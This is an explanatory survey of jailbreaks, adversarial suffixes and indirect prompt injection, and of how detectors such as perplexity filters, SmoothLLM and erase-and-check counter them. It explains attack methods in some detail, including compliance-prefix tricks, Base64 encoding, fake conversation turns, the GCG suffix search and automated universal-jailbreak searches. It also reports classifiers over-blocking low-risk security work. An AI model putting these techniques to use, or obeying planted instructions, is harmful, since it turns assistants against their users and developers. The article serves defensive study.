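# Detecting jailbreaks, adversarial suffixes and prompt injection in AI models and agents

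## How AI applications mix instructions and data, and where detectors sit

A prompt shield is a detector that screens the text reaching a large language model for attempts to take control of the model. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors, write by predicting the next piece of text. Companies now connect these models to mailboxes, web browsers and internal databases, so anyone who takes control of a model can often reach those too.

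Some attacks come from a model's users, who try to get it to break its developer's rules. Others come from outsiders, who plant instructions in emails, web pages or documents that someone else's model may read. An everyday office task can show how both arise.

Suppose a company offers an email assistant, and a user asks it to summarise the inbox. Two sets of rules already apply. The underlying model's developer has given it safety training, further training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for instructions on making a weapon. The company has added a system prompt, text at the start of every conversation that sets out what the assistant is for, which tools it can use and what it must not do. The model then reads the emails, many of them from strangers and some containing requests.

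Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, simulated such an email client on Microsoft's Phi-3-medium. The system prompt let the model send emails at the user's request but forbade it to act on requests inside the emails, and the task was only to summarise. In one email, a colleague named Daniel wrote about a team-building event and asked for a reply to confirm. The model issued the command to send one, though Daniel had meant the request for a human and was not attempting an attack.

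### One stream of tokens

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, defines the context window as the maximum number of tokens a model can use in one call, including both input and output. The system prompt, the user's message and the emails must all fit inside it.

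An assistant that can search and send mail is an agent, which is a language model that calls tools in a loop and reads their outputs before deciding the next step. The application sends the model the system prompt, a list of tools and the user's request. The model answers with a tool call, which is a structured request such as one to search the inbox. The surrounding software runs the search and appends the result, called the tool output, to the prompt. The model then runs again on the longer prompt, and continues this way until it writes a message to the user instead of another tool call. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it writes that message. Each new prompt begins with the entire previous one, so an email that the assistant opened at the second step is still there at the twentieth, unless the software has condensed the history to save space.

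Developers label the parts of a model's input. In the format that OpenAI documents for gpt-oss, its family of open models, special tokens mark where each message begins and ends, and a header gives the message's role. The roles, from most to least authority, are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. An email that the assistant fetches arrives as a tool message, so it has the least authority. But the headers are also tokens in the same sequence as the rest of the text, and no separate mechanism executes the text under one header and only stores the text under another. The model has to learn the difference in training, and may not learn it well.

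In *Prompt injection*, a collection of posts, Willison (2025) traces the whole problem to this flattening of instructions and data into one list of integers. Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. David C argues that the analogy can mislead in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Databases can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's entry separately so that the engine never interprets the entry as a command. A language model has nowhere to apply this separation, because it only predicts the next token. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of that kind.

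Telephone networks once had a similar flaw. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how control signals and voices used to share a line, so a caller who whistled the right tones could operate the network. In the 1980s, a new standard called Signaling System 7 fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel.

Zverev and colleagues devised a measure of how well models separate instructions from data when both arrive through the same channel. They take a task, such as judging whether a sentence about a product launch is positive or negative, and add an unrelated question: what is a group of crows called? In one run the question is among the instructions, and the model should answer it. In another it is in the data, and the model should treat it as more text to judge. The word "murder" in the output shows that the model answered. The separation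 score is the fraction of questions answered among the instructions that the model leaves unanswered in the data. A model that answers 100 questions among the instructions and still answers 60 of them in the data scores 0.4. On a set of 9,160 test cases, no model achieved high separation. The usual remedies, better prompts and further training, either changed little or made the model less useful. Zverev and colleagues argue that safety training does not help much because it teaches a model to reject harmful content. Daniel's request was harmless, and it should have been rejected because of its source.

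Newer models resist crude attacks better. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested agents by asking them to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. Most of the models obeyed the command in 0–2% of attempts, but gpt-oss-20b obeyed in 26%. When the page also included a passage that imitated the model's own reasoning, the rate rose to 56–70% for every model.

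To find out why, they trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations and estimate which role it assigns to each token. The training texts were identical except for their role labels, so the probes could learn only the labels' effect. The researchers then took text that users had typed in 200 real conversations and relabelled it as tool output. Across four open models, the probes still scored this text as 76–88% "user", though the score should have been near zero if labels determined how the model represented roles. The scores also predicted whether an attack would hijack the model. In 1,000 attempts that varied the framing around one fixed command, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the command scored lowest as user text and 70% where it scored highest.

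These models therefore treat a label as one clue among several, and the attacker controls the others. Ye and colleagues probed only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may represent roles more cleanly. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes building the distinction between instructions and data into the model. An ordinary model converts a token into the same vector of numbers wherever it appears, whereas ASIDE rotates the vectors of data tokens. Models with this change separated instructions from data better, even without training aimed at safety.

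### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

People often use the two terms interchangeably. Asking who attacks, whose rules break and who suffers pulls them apart.

In a direct jailbreak, the attacker is the user. The owner of the inbox might put a request for a weapon recipe inside a bedtime story to try to get it past safety training. The user is trying to break rules set by the model's developer or by the company that wrote the system prompt, and any harm falls on the developer, that company or the public. According to Willison, the usual result is an embarrassing screenshot, and the worst is that the model helps someone commit a real crime.

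In an indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by placing instructions in content that the model reads while working for that user. Microsoft, explaining its own defences, lists two main kinds of damage: the attacker obtains the user's data, or the application uses the user's credentials to take actions the user never intended. An injection of this kind that makes an agent act against its user's wishes is called agent hijacking. The attack may not break any of the model's safety rules. For example, the owner of an inbox may ask an agent every week to forward last quarter's sales figures, but the same request is an attack when it comes from a stranger's email.

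Writers define prompt injection differently. Willison includes any attack that exploits the joining of trusted and untrusted text, such as a user overriding a translation app's prompt to make it talk like a pirate. Microsoft calls that case direct prompt injection and uses "indirect" for attacks by third parties. The categories also overlap in practice, since many developers put their applications' safety rules in the system prompt, where text from either the user or a third party can override them.

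The distinction matters to anyone buying a detector. A detector trained on examples of jailbreaks may catch the weapon recipe in the bedtime story but miss an email that asks the assistant to forward the sales figures, because the email doesn't resemble a jailbreak. Willison pointed out this danger in 2024.

### Four points for a detector

Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, lists four points where a check can run: the user's input, the tool call, the tool response and the output. The detector at each point reads different content as the assistant works through the inbox.

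A detector at the user input scans the user's message. If the user asks for a summary of an email, the request is harmless, and scanning it can't reveal what a stranger has put in the email. This position suits direct jailbreaks, where the user's message is itself the attack. Many of the detectors here are input classifiers, models that score a text as attack or harmless before the main model acts on it.

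A detector on the tool output scans the emails before the model reads them, so it is the first point where a planted instruction can be caught. But ordinary emails often contain instructions too. Daniel's message contained one, and blocking it would have kept a legitimate email from the user.

A detector placed before an action examines the tool call the model proposes, including the recipient and contents, and can compare it with the user's request. For example, a user who asked for a summary has no obvious need to send files to an unknown address. This check doesn't have to recognise the wording of the attack, but by the time it runs, the model may already be following the attacker's instructions.

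A detector at the model output reads the final answer and can stop forbidden content and some data theft. Microsoft describes answers containing an image whose web address includes stolen data, which the user's browser sends to the attacker when it loads the image. Checking the final answer is too late to stop an email that the agent has already sent.

Products combine these positions. Microsoft says its Prompt Shields looks for jailbreaks in user input and for planted instructions in both user input and tool outputs. Coverage depends on configuration. Foundry offers the two tool positions only for agents, and only in preview. If an agent has a custom set of checks, that set entirely replaces the checks on the underlying model, and tool traffic goes unscanned unless the set includes it. Labelling matters to detectors as well as to models. Microsoft reports that its filters perform better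 when the application marks which parts of a prompt are system text, user text and earlier model output.

Other schemes divide the same path into more or fewer checkpoints. OpenAI's toolkit for agents has input, output and tool guardrails. Tool guardrails can inspect a call's arguments or its results, and the toolkit can also pause for a person's approval before a sensitive action. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification has eight checkpoints, including the agent's start-up and shutdown and just before and after each model call. Text that a detector flags is not always blocked. In Foundry, a check on a model can block the text or only attach a note to it, while the Agent Control Specification also allows a check to issue a warning or escalate the decision.

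### Measuring detectors and attacks

Four measures recur in the research on these systems. The figures in the table are invented for illustration.

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, or true-positive rate | The share of attacks that a detector flags | It flags 90 of 100 malicious emails: 90% |
| False-positive rate | The share of harmless texts that a detector flags | It flags 20 of 2,000 harmless emails: 1% |
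| Attack success rate | The share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal | 3 of 100 malicious emails make the assistant forward a file: 3% |
| Success within *k* attempts | The share of targets that give way at least once in *k* attempts | 40 of 50 test inboxes give way within 10 attempts: 80% |

A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate, because a detector that flags everything detects 100% of attacks. Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a text counts as an attack. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. In daily use, the share of alarms that are false also depends on how rare attacks are.

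The detection rate also doesn't determine the attack success rate, because the model may ignore some of the attacks that the detector misses. Of the ten malicious emails that the detector in the table misses, the model might ignore seven, which leaves the 3% in the third row. The attack success rate also depends on which attacks are tested, and a single good attack can succeed far more often than the average attack in a benchmark. For example, Willison (2026) relays a report by the security researcher Johann Rehberger of an attack that works 80% of the time against the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

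Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At a success rate of 1%, a hundred attempts give the attacker a 63% chance. Real attempts are seldom independent, so the actual chance is higher than the formula gives if the attacker learns from each failure, and lower if they keep repeating a hopeless approach.

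NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Participants succeeded at least once against every model, but the number of successful attacks varied sharply between models.

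## Direct jailbreaks by the user

Safety training comes late in a model's development, after the model has learned to continue almost any kind of text and follow instructions. Many jailbreaks use these earlier abilities to get around the safety training.

### Why safety training gives way

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two causes of jailbreaks, one of which is competing objectives. A model learns to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a user can write a request that makes these goals conflict. For example, the user can ask the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless. In ordinary writing, a refusal rarely comes after such a phrase, so the most likely continuation is the forbidden answer.

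This trick worked on 22% of 32 harmful requests to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. When the researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, the rate fell to 6%, close to the 3% for requests with no trick. Rules that banned the usual wording of a refusal worked on 25% of requests, and reversing those rules worked on none.

The other cause is mismatched generalisation. A model picks up its abilities from a vast range of text but learns to refuse from a much narrower set of examples. GPT-4 could follow instructions in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, though its safety training probably contained no harmful requests in that form. Jailbreaks that used Base64 for both the request and the answer worked 34% of the time. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was less vulnerable to this attack because it mostly couldn't understand the encoded requests.

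Techniques that were weak alone worked much better in combination. Together, the phrase of agreement, the ban on refusals and the encoding worked on 56% of requests to GPT-4, and adding constraints on style, format and content raised this to 94%. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also reports that attacks a model resists one at a time can succeed when combined, perhaps because the result is further from anything in the safety training. A detector that has learned each technique separately may also miss combinations of them.

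Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect the models' weights or training data, so their evidence for the two causes is indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the explanation a prominent hypothesis and the failures poorly understood. If the explanation is right, making models larger will not solve the problem, because the conflict lies in what developers train models to do, and safety training may not cover each new ability. A safety filter should also be about as capable as the model it protects, because a filter that can't read Base64, for example, can't recognise a harmful request written in it.

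### What the attacks look like

Microsoft says its Prompt Shields product recognises four classes of user attack: attempts to change the rules, invented conversation turns, role-play and encoding. Attackers can also escalate gradually over many messages.

In an attempt to change the rules, the user tells the model to disregard its instructions or to become a new assistant that has none. Few ordinary requests mention the model's instructions, so the wording stands out. But some harmless prompts can look like attacks, such as when a user tells the assistant to forget the last draft and start again, or a security trainer pastes in a known attack to ask how it works. Microsoft's example of a harmless prompt, a question about the conclusions of yesterday's meeting, is far easier to tell from an attack than either of these.

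Some users write both sides of a conversation in a single message, including turns in which the assistant appears to have already dropped its rules, and the model may continue in the same way. The research on role confusion described earlier helps explain why, since models judge who is speaking partly by style. Speaker names and turn markers inside a user's message are a clue. The application also holds the real history, so software could check whether the quoted turns took place. However, chat logs pasted in for a summary, interview transcripts and scenes from plays have the same layout.

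In a role-play jailbreak, the user asks the model to speak as a character without restrictions. A detector can look for prompts that give the model a new identity, especially one with supposedly unlimited freedom. But novelists and people playing games do this too, and Microsoft's definition of role-play also includes attributing emotions or opinions to the system, which many people do in casual conversation. Often a detector can tell whether the story was a pretext only from the model's answer. For example, a villain in a thriller can threaten to poison someone without giving a dose, so an answer that includes one suggests a pretext.

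A model that is strict about role-play can also refuse harmless requests. Claude v1.3, a 2023 model from Anthropic, had apparently been trained against harmful role-play, and it resisted every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried. But it also refused a harmless request in the same framing, and other kinds of attack still worked on it.

Encoding hides the words that a filter might look for. Besides Base64, users can use ciphers, Morse code, split words, synonyms or another language. Long strings of characters that form no words are easy to spot, and a detector can try to decode them and scan the result, but synonyms and translations don't produce such strings. Programmers often have good reasons to paste encoded data into a chat, but a request for an encoded answer is a further clue, and Microsoft counts such a request as an attack in itself. On GPT-4, encoding both the question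 and the answer worked on 34% of requests, compared with 9% for encoding only the question and 6% for encoding only the answer.

In gradual escalation, each message may be acceptable when the whole conversation is not. A detector that scores each message alone can't take the earlier ones into account. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a test on Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but lacks the extra safeguards of Fable 5, the version for general release. A simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a separate technical question. The model refused the later requests because of what the earlier ones had already assembled.

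Long conversations seem harder for the models as well. Fable 5 responded harmlessly to every harmful request about child safety sent as a single message, but behaved appropriately throughout only 88% of longer conversations on the subject. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since a conversation fails if any one reply is inappropriate. A detector could track where a conversation is heading, though a curious student who asks steadily more detailed questions may look much like an attacker until near the end.

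Requests about computer security are especially hard to classify because a harmless request and a harmful one can have identical wording. Anthropic's description of Fable 5's safeguards notes that penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their own systems, do much of what criminals do. The difference is who is asking and with whose permission, and a classifier can't verify either from the prompt. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The wider margin blocks a large fraction of low-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and sometimes debugging or log analysis.

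General tests of over-refusal can miss this problem. On a broad set of sensitive but acceptable questions, Fable 5 refused only 0.01% through Anthropic's API and 0.49% in its chat app. Microsoft suggests that developers with too many false alarms log flagged prompts instead of blocking them, and check which class of attack triggers the detector.

### Universal jailbreaks and repeated attempts

A criminal who wants a model's help to build a weapon or break into a network needs answers to many questions, and finding a new trick for each would be slow. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker can reuse the same template for one request after another. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, compares it to a recipe for consistently extracting harmful, accurate information. Davies leads the red team, a group that simulates attacks, at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests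 leading models.

Testers disagree about what makes a jailbreak universal. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as biology or cybersecurity. In its tests of cyber safeguards, Anthropic uses the word only for attacks that unlock most or all tasks in the field. People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its launch and that Anthropic denied the jailbreak was real. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks based on four factors: the jailbreak's breadth, how much the attacker gains, how easily they can turn the technique into a working attack, and how easily they can find the technique.

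Reusing a jailbreak template helps the defender, because the fixed part of the template appears in every request. Once a developer has a copy, it can train a classifier to recognise the technique. Anthropic did this after a report of a narrow bypass in Fable 5, and says the new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Such classifiers only work against attacks the developer knows about, and on models it hosts. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can switch the classifier off.

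An attacker who fails with one jailbreak can try another. The best single attack on Claude v1.3 worked on 84% of the 32 requests, but every request succumbed to at least one of the 28 attacks that Wei and colleagues counted. Attackers can also automate their attempts. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how Davies's team sent thousands of automated prompts to a model that had refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture, until it gave a full recipe.

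*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes an automated search for jailbreak templates. FAR.AI used more than 60 publicly documented techniques to build 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts, then tried them on each of four leading models. The random combinations alone yielded 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At those rates, an attacker with no expertise would need to try an average of about 16 random combinations to find a universal jailbreak for Grok and 56 for Gemini.

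Repeated attempts can also expose an attacker, because an account that sends hundreds of variations on a refused request stands out even if a detector would pass most of them individually. Some developers look for malicious users and ban them.

### How the effort has changed

Engadget's *UK's AI Safety Institute easily jailbreaks major LLMs* reports that, in the institute's early tests, four unnamed models answered 98–100% of harmful questions after relatively simple attacks.

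The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading model, using an attack that was already public. Another leading model, released six months later, took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The institute still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

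The progress was uneven. One model Davies describes took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Jailbreak times for recent models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours, though Davies calls this a rough metric. He attributes the gains mainly to targeted investment in extra training and in separate classifiers such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. General ability mattered much less. In data from a public attack contest, models' scores on a standard capability benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness, which fits the 2023 argument that scale alone would not solve the problem. Attackers are improving too. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

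In May 2026 The Star reported that Davies's team had got OpenAI's newest ChatGPT to give hacking tips in about six hours. The team then tested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards before its June release. Within a few hours it had a jailbreak that worked for single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the attack sometimes got an agent to complete several malicious steps, but not reliably to finish a long task. The institute warned that these results were interim and that the times were not comparable with those from its other tests, because it had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks. The times therefore can't simply be treated as a continuation of the trend from ten minutes to seven hours.

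Anthropic also ran a public bug bounty. Participants made roughly 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took about 1,000 hours, and found two single-task jailbreaks but no universal one. They attacked an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which had safeguards similar to Fable 5's. They couldn't use heavily automated attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, though a real attacker might do either.

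Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind and break a task into smaller pieces. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 under their default safeguards. Because all three models faced the same attacker, this is better evidence of improvement than comparing hours across separate tests. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, still managed to jailbreak Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards and use it to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, after spending five days adapting the method to the launch version.

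Those tests cover only cybersecurity. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A panel of three other models checked every apparent success. Both targets resisted most of the attacks, but the overall figures understated the remaining weakness.

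By July, companies differed greatly in how hard their models were to jailbreak. In FAR.AI's tests, finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI spent more than $14,200 on the same search without finding one for either Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It calls its standard a floor because it used only public techniques, and an attacker with new ones might succeed where its search failed. Attackers can also switch to a less protected model if one refuses them.

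Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which followed in September, reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the highest level on the company's scale. It also reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. But the underlying model gave undesirable answers to harmful single-message requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. The safeguards around a model can therefore work well even when the model itself has become slightly worse at refusing.

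## Adversarial suffixes and the statistical tests for them

People thought up most of the jailbreaks described so far, even if software then combined them. An adversarial suffix instead comes from a numerical search. A program keeps changing a short string of tokens until adding it to the end of a harmful request makes a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the method that most later work builds on. GCG's suffixes look so unlike human writing that researchers soon proposed simple statistical tests to catch them.

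### How the search works

GCG needs a number that falls as the attack gets closer to working. Call the request *x*, the suffix *s* and the opening of a compliant answer *y*. The opening agrees to help and restates the request. The number, called the loss, is

L(*s*) = −log p(*y* | *x*, *s*)

where p(*y* | *x*, *s*) is the probability that the model begins its answer with *y* after reading *x* and *s*. If a suffix raises that probability from one in a million to one in two, the loss falls from 13.8 to 0.7.

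The loss covers only the opening of the model's reply, because GCG relies on the same weakness as the jailbreak Wei and colleagues tested, which makes the model begin with a phrase of agreement. The target opening also restates the request, because a search for agreement alone could produce a suffix that changes the subject, for example by asking for a joke.

Improving the suffix is hard because tokens are discrete. A program attacking an image classifier can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether that helps, but one attacking a language model can only swap one token for another. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix allows about 640,000 single swaps at every step, and running the model on each would take far too long.

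The gradient, which measures how sensitive the loss is to each part of the input, gives a rough estimate of how every possible swap would change the loss. The estimate can be wrong because it assumes the loss changes linearly, and a swap is a large jump. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps. It runs the model on a sample of the shortlist, keeps the swap with the lowest loss, and repeats the process for hundreds of rounds.

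The loss does not depend on whether a person can read the suffix. Almost all token sequences are nonsense, so a search that ignores meaning usually produces a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and foreign words.

To make one suffix work for many requests, Zou and colleagues searched for a suffix that lowered the total loss across 25 requests. They then tested it on 100 requests that the search hadn't used. It succeeded on 98% of them against Vicuna-7B and 84% against Llama-2-7B-Chat, two open models from 2023.

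### Transfer between models

The gradient calculation needs the model's weights, which most leading companies keep secret for their best models. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on open models, including Vicuna, and tried them on closed ones. They tried several suffixes on each of 388 requests. At least one suffix worked for 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 66.0% to Google's PaLM-2 and 46.9% to GPT-4, but only 2.1% to Claude 2. Without a suffix, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of requests and GPT-4 with 8.0%. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, which may explain why suffixes optimised on it worked so well on OpenAI's models.

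Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) found that such suffixes transferred inconsistently between models, although many readers had concluded that they would work on almost any model. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, they tested 13 open models. They also reproduced the earlier finding of transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Suffixes optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco models did not, on average, increase harmful answers from Llama2-7B-Chat or from two other models trained with preference optimisation, which teaches a model from comparisons between better and worse answers. Suffixes didn't even transfer reliably between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating examples were far more vulnerable.

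Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) later looked for the cause inside the models. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, they generated 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four open models. They also computed each model's "refusal direction", which is its average internal activations on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. Earlier work had shown that adding this direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, while subtracting it suppresses refusals of harmful ones.

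The suffixes that transferred best tended to push the activations strongly away from the refusal direction. Requests that activated this direction only weakly were easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between two requests poorly predicted whether one suffix would work on both. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2.

Attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the others, also seems to matter. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined 350 GCG suffixes and found that the more requests a suffix worked on, the more strongly it captured the model's attention. This held even among attempts the model refused, so the effect isn't just a by-product of success.

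### The perplexity test

A language model assigns a probability to each token in a text, so it can also measure how surprising the text is. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−mean log-probability per token)

A token with a log-probability of −3 has a probability of about one in 20. If the average log-probability is −3, the perplexity is *e*³, or about 20, the same as if each token had been drawn from 20 equally likely ones.

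Suppose a request has 40 ordinary tokens whose log-probabilities average −3, and an attacker adds 20 suffix tokens that average −9. They sum to −120 − 180 = −300 over 60 tokens, so the mean is −5 and the perplexity rises to about 148. A filter with a threshold of 100 would flag the prompt. But if the same suffix follows 400 ordinary tokens, the mean is −1,380 / 420, or about −3.29, and the perplexity is about 27, which is below the threshold.

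| Text that the filter scores | Mean log-probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 40 ordinary tokens | −3 | about 20 |
| 40 ordinary tokens and 20 suffix tokens | −5 | about 148 |
| 400 ordinary tokens and 20 suffix tokens | −3.29 | about 27 |
| A window over the 20 suffix tokens alone | −9 | about 8,100 |

These figures are invented, but *LatentBreak* (2025) describes the same dilution in real attacks that combine a suffix of about 25 tokens with a template of about 500. A windowed filter avoids this by scoring each short window of text and flagging the prompt if any window exceeds the threshold. But a long harmless prompt has many windows, and a single odd one, such as one containing a web address, can get the prompt flagged.

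*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexities from different language models aren't comparable, so an operator who changes the model that calculates them has to set a new threshold.

### How well perplexity filters work

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated 1,407 prompts with GCG and measured their perplexity with GPT-2, a small older model. After they excluded prompts in which GCG had left its starting string unchanged, every attack had a perplexity above 200, and nearly 90% were above 1,000.

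They compared these with about 175,000 harmless prompts. Most scored much lower, but some scored ten times as high as the attacks. High scores came especially from short prompts that contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns of the same problem with code, web addresses and mathematics.

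Length helped separate the two groups, because a GCG prompt contains a whole request plus a long suffix, while many of the strangest harmless prompts were very short. Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on perplexity and length together, which they say resolved the false positives. In the test set, it caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks. It missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, whose perplexity was similar to that of ordinary text.

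Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested plain and windowed filters on five open models. They set each threshold at the highest score that any harmful request in a standard benchmark received without a suffix. The plain filter let through at most 1% of GCG prompts on any model, and the windowed filter let through none. But the plain filter also flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. When one of the models was used for scoring, the windowed filter flagged 16% of harmless prompts.

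Jain and colleagues thought rejecting so many legitimate requests was untenable. They suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences, or using the flags to help find malicious users. Developers can then tolerate more false alarms, because a flag leads to a delay or a second check instead of a refusal.

Jain and colleagues also searched for suffixes that would both jailbreak the model and have low perplexity, but the two goals conflicted. When the suffixes nearly always passed the plain filter, they were hardly more effective than the request alone, and only 20% of them passed the windowed filter. The researchers thought this might be because the available search methods were weak, and left open whether better ones would overcome the filter.

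### SmoothLLM

GCG suffixes are also fragile, because the search optimizes one exact string and does not test whether altered versions still work. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters could cut its success rate below 1%.

SmoothLLM turns this into a defence. It makes several copies of the incoming prompt, randomly changes some characters in each and runs the model on all of them. A separate check classifies each answer as a jailbreak or not, and the system returns one of the answers in the majority. Because it changes characters throughout the prompt, it works without first detecting or locating a suffix.

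Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and about half of those to Llama 2. When SmoothLLM used more than six copies of each prompt with random character swaps, the success rate fell below 1% on both models. Even two copies reduced it to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. Robey and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack optimised against an approximation of SmoothLLM, but it did no better than ordinary GCG.

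They also derived a formula for the chance that the defence works, assuming that a suffix fails if at least *k* of its characters change and succeeds otherwise. The value of *k*, the length of the prompt and the share of characters changed determine α, the probability that a single altered copy defeats the attack. The defence works if at least half the copies defeat the attack. With ten copies and an α of 0.8, for example, the chance of this is 99.4%. The formula doesn't apply to attacks that still work when a few characters change, such as a request for forbidden information framed as a story, which can still be understood with several typing errors.

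SmoothLLM was less effective against readable attacks such as PAIR, which uses one language model to write natural-sounding jailbreaks for another. It halved PAIR's success rate against Vicuna and GPT-4, but cut it by a factor of 29 against GPT-3.5. Across four models, SmoothLLM reduced the rate by an average of 60%, compared with 32% for a perplexity filter.

Each copy requires another run of the model, so ten copies take about ten times as much computation as an ordinary answer. Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker still needs far more, since GCG takes about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix. This comparison makes the defence look somewhat more efficient than it is, because the attacker can reuse a suffix and the defender has to process every harmless prompt in the same way.

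Changing the characters can also make the model's answers less accurate. Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies and 5% of characters altered. A variant that answers the original prompt when the vote finds no attack avoided such a loss on a test of instruction-following.

### Erase-and-check and its guarantee

A perplexity filter may fail against suffixes found by the next search method. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) wanted a detector with provable performance on every suffix up to a certain length, including ones no one has found yet.

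The erase-and-check procedure uses an ordinary safety filter that labels a text harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to *d* tokens. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the procedure flags the prompt.

The certificate guarantees that if the filter flags a harmful prompt on its own, erase-and-check will also flag that prompt with any suffix of up to *d* tokens. For example, suppose the attacker adds 15 tokens and *d* is 20. One of the shortened versions has lost exactly those 15 tokens, so it is the original prompt, which the filter flags. The guarantee holds regardless of how the attacker chose the suffix or whether it reads fluently.

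The procedure's detection rate under such attacks is therefore at least the filter's rate on the same prompts without suffixes, and researchers can measure that rate without running an attack. A filter built on Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 harmful prompts. One built on DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, flagged all 120 in its test set. Those 120 prompts came from the same benchmark as the harmful prompts in its training data, so the filter may not detect other kinds of harmful requests at that rate.

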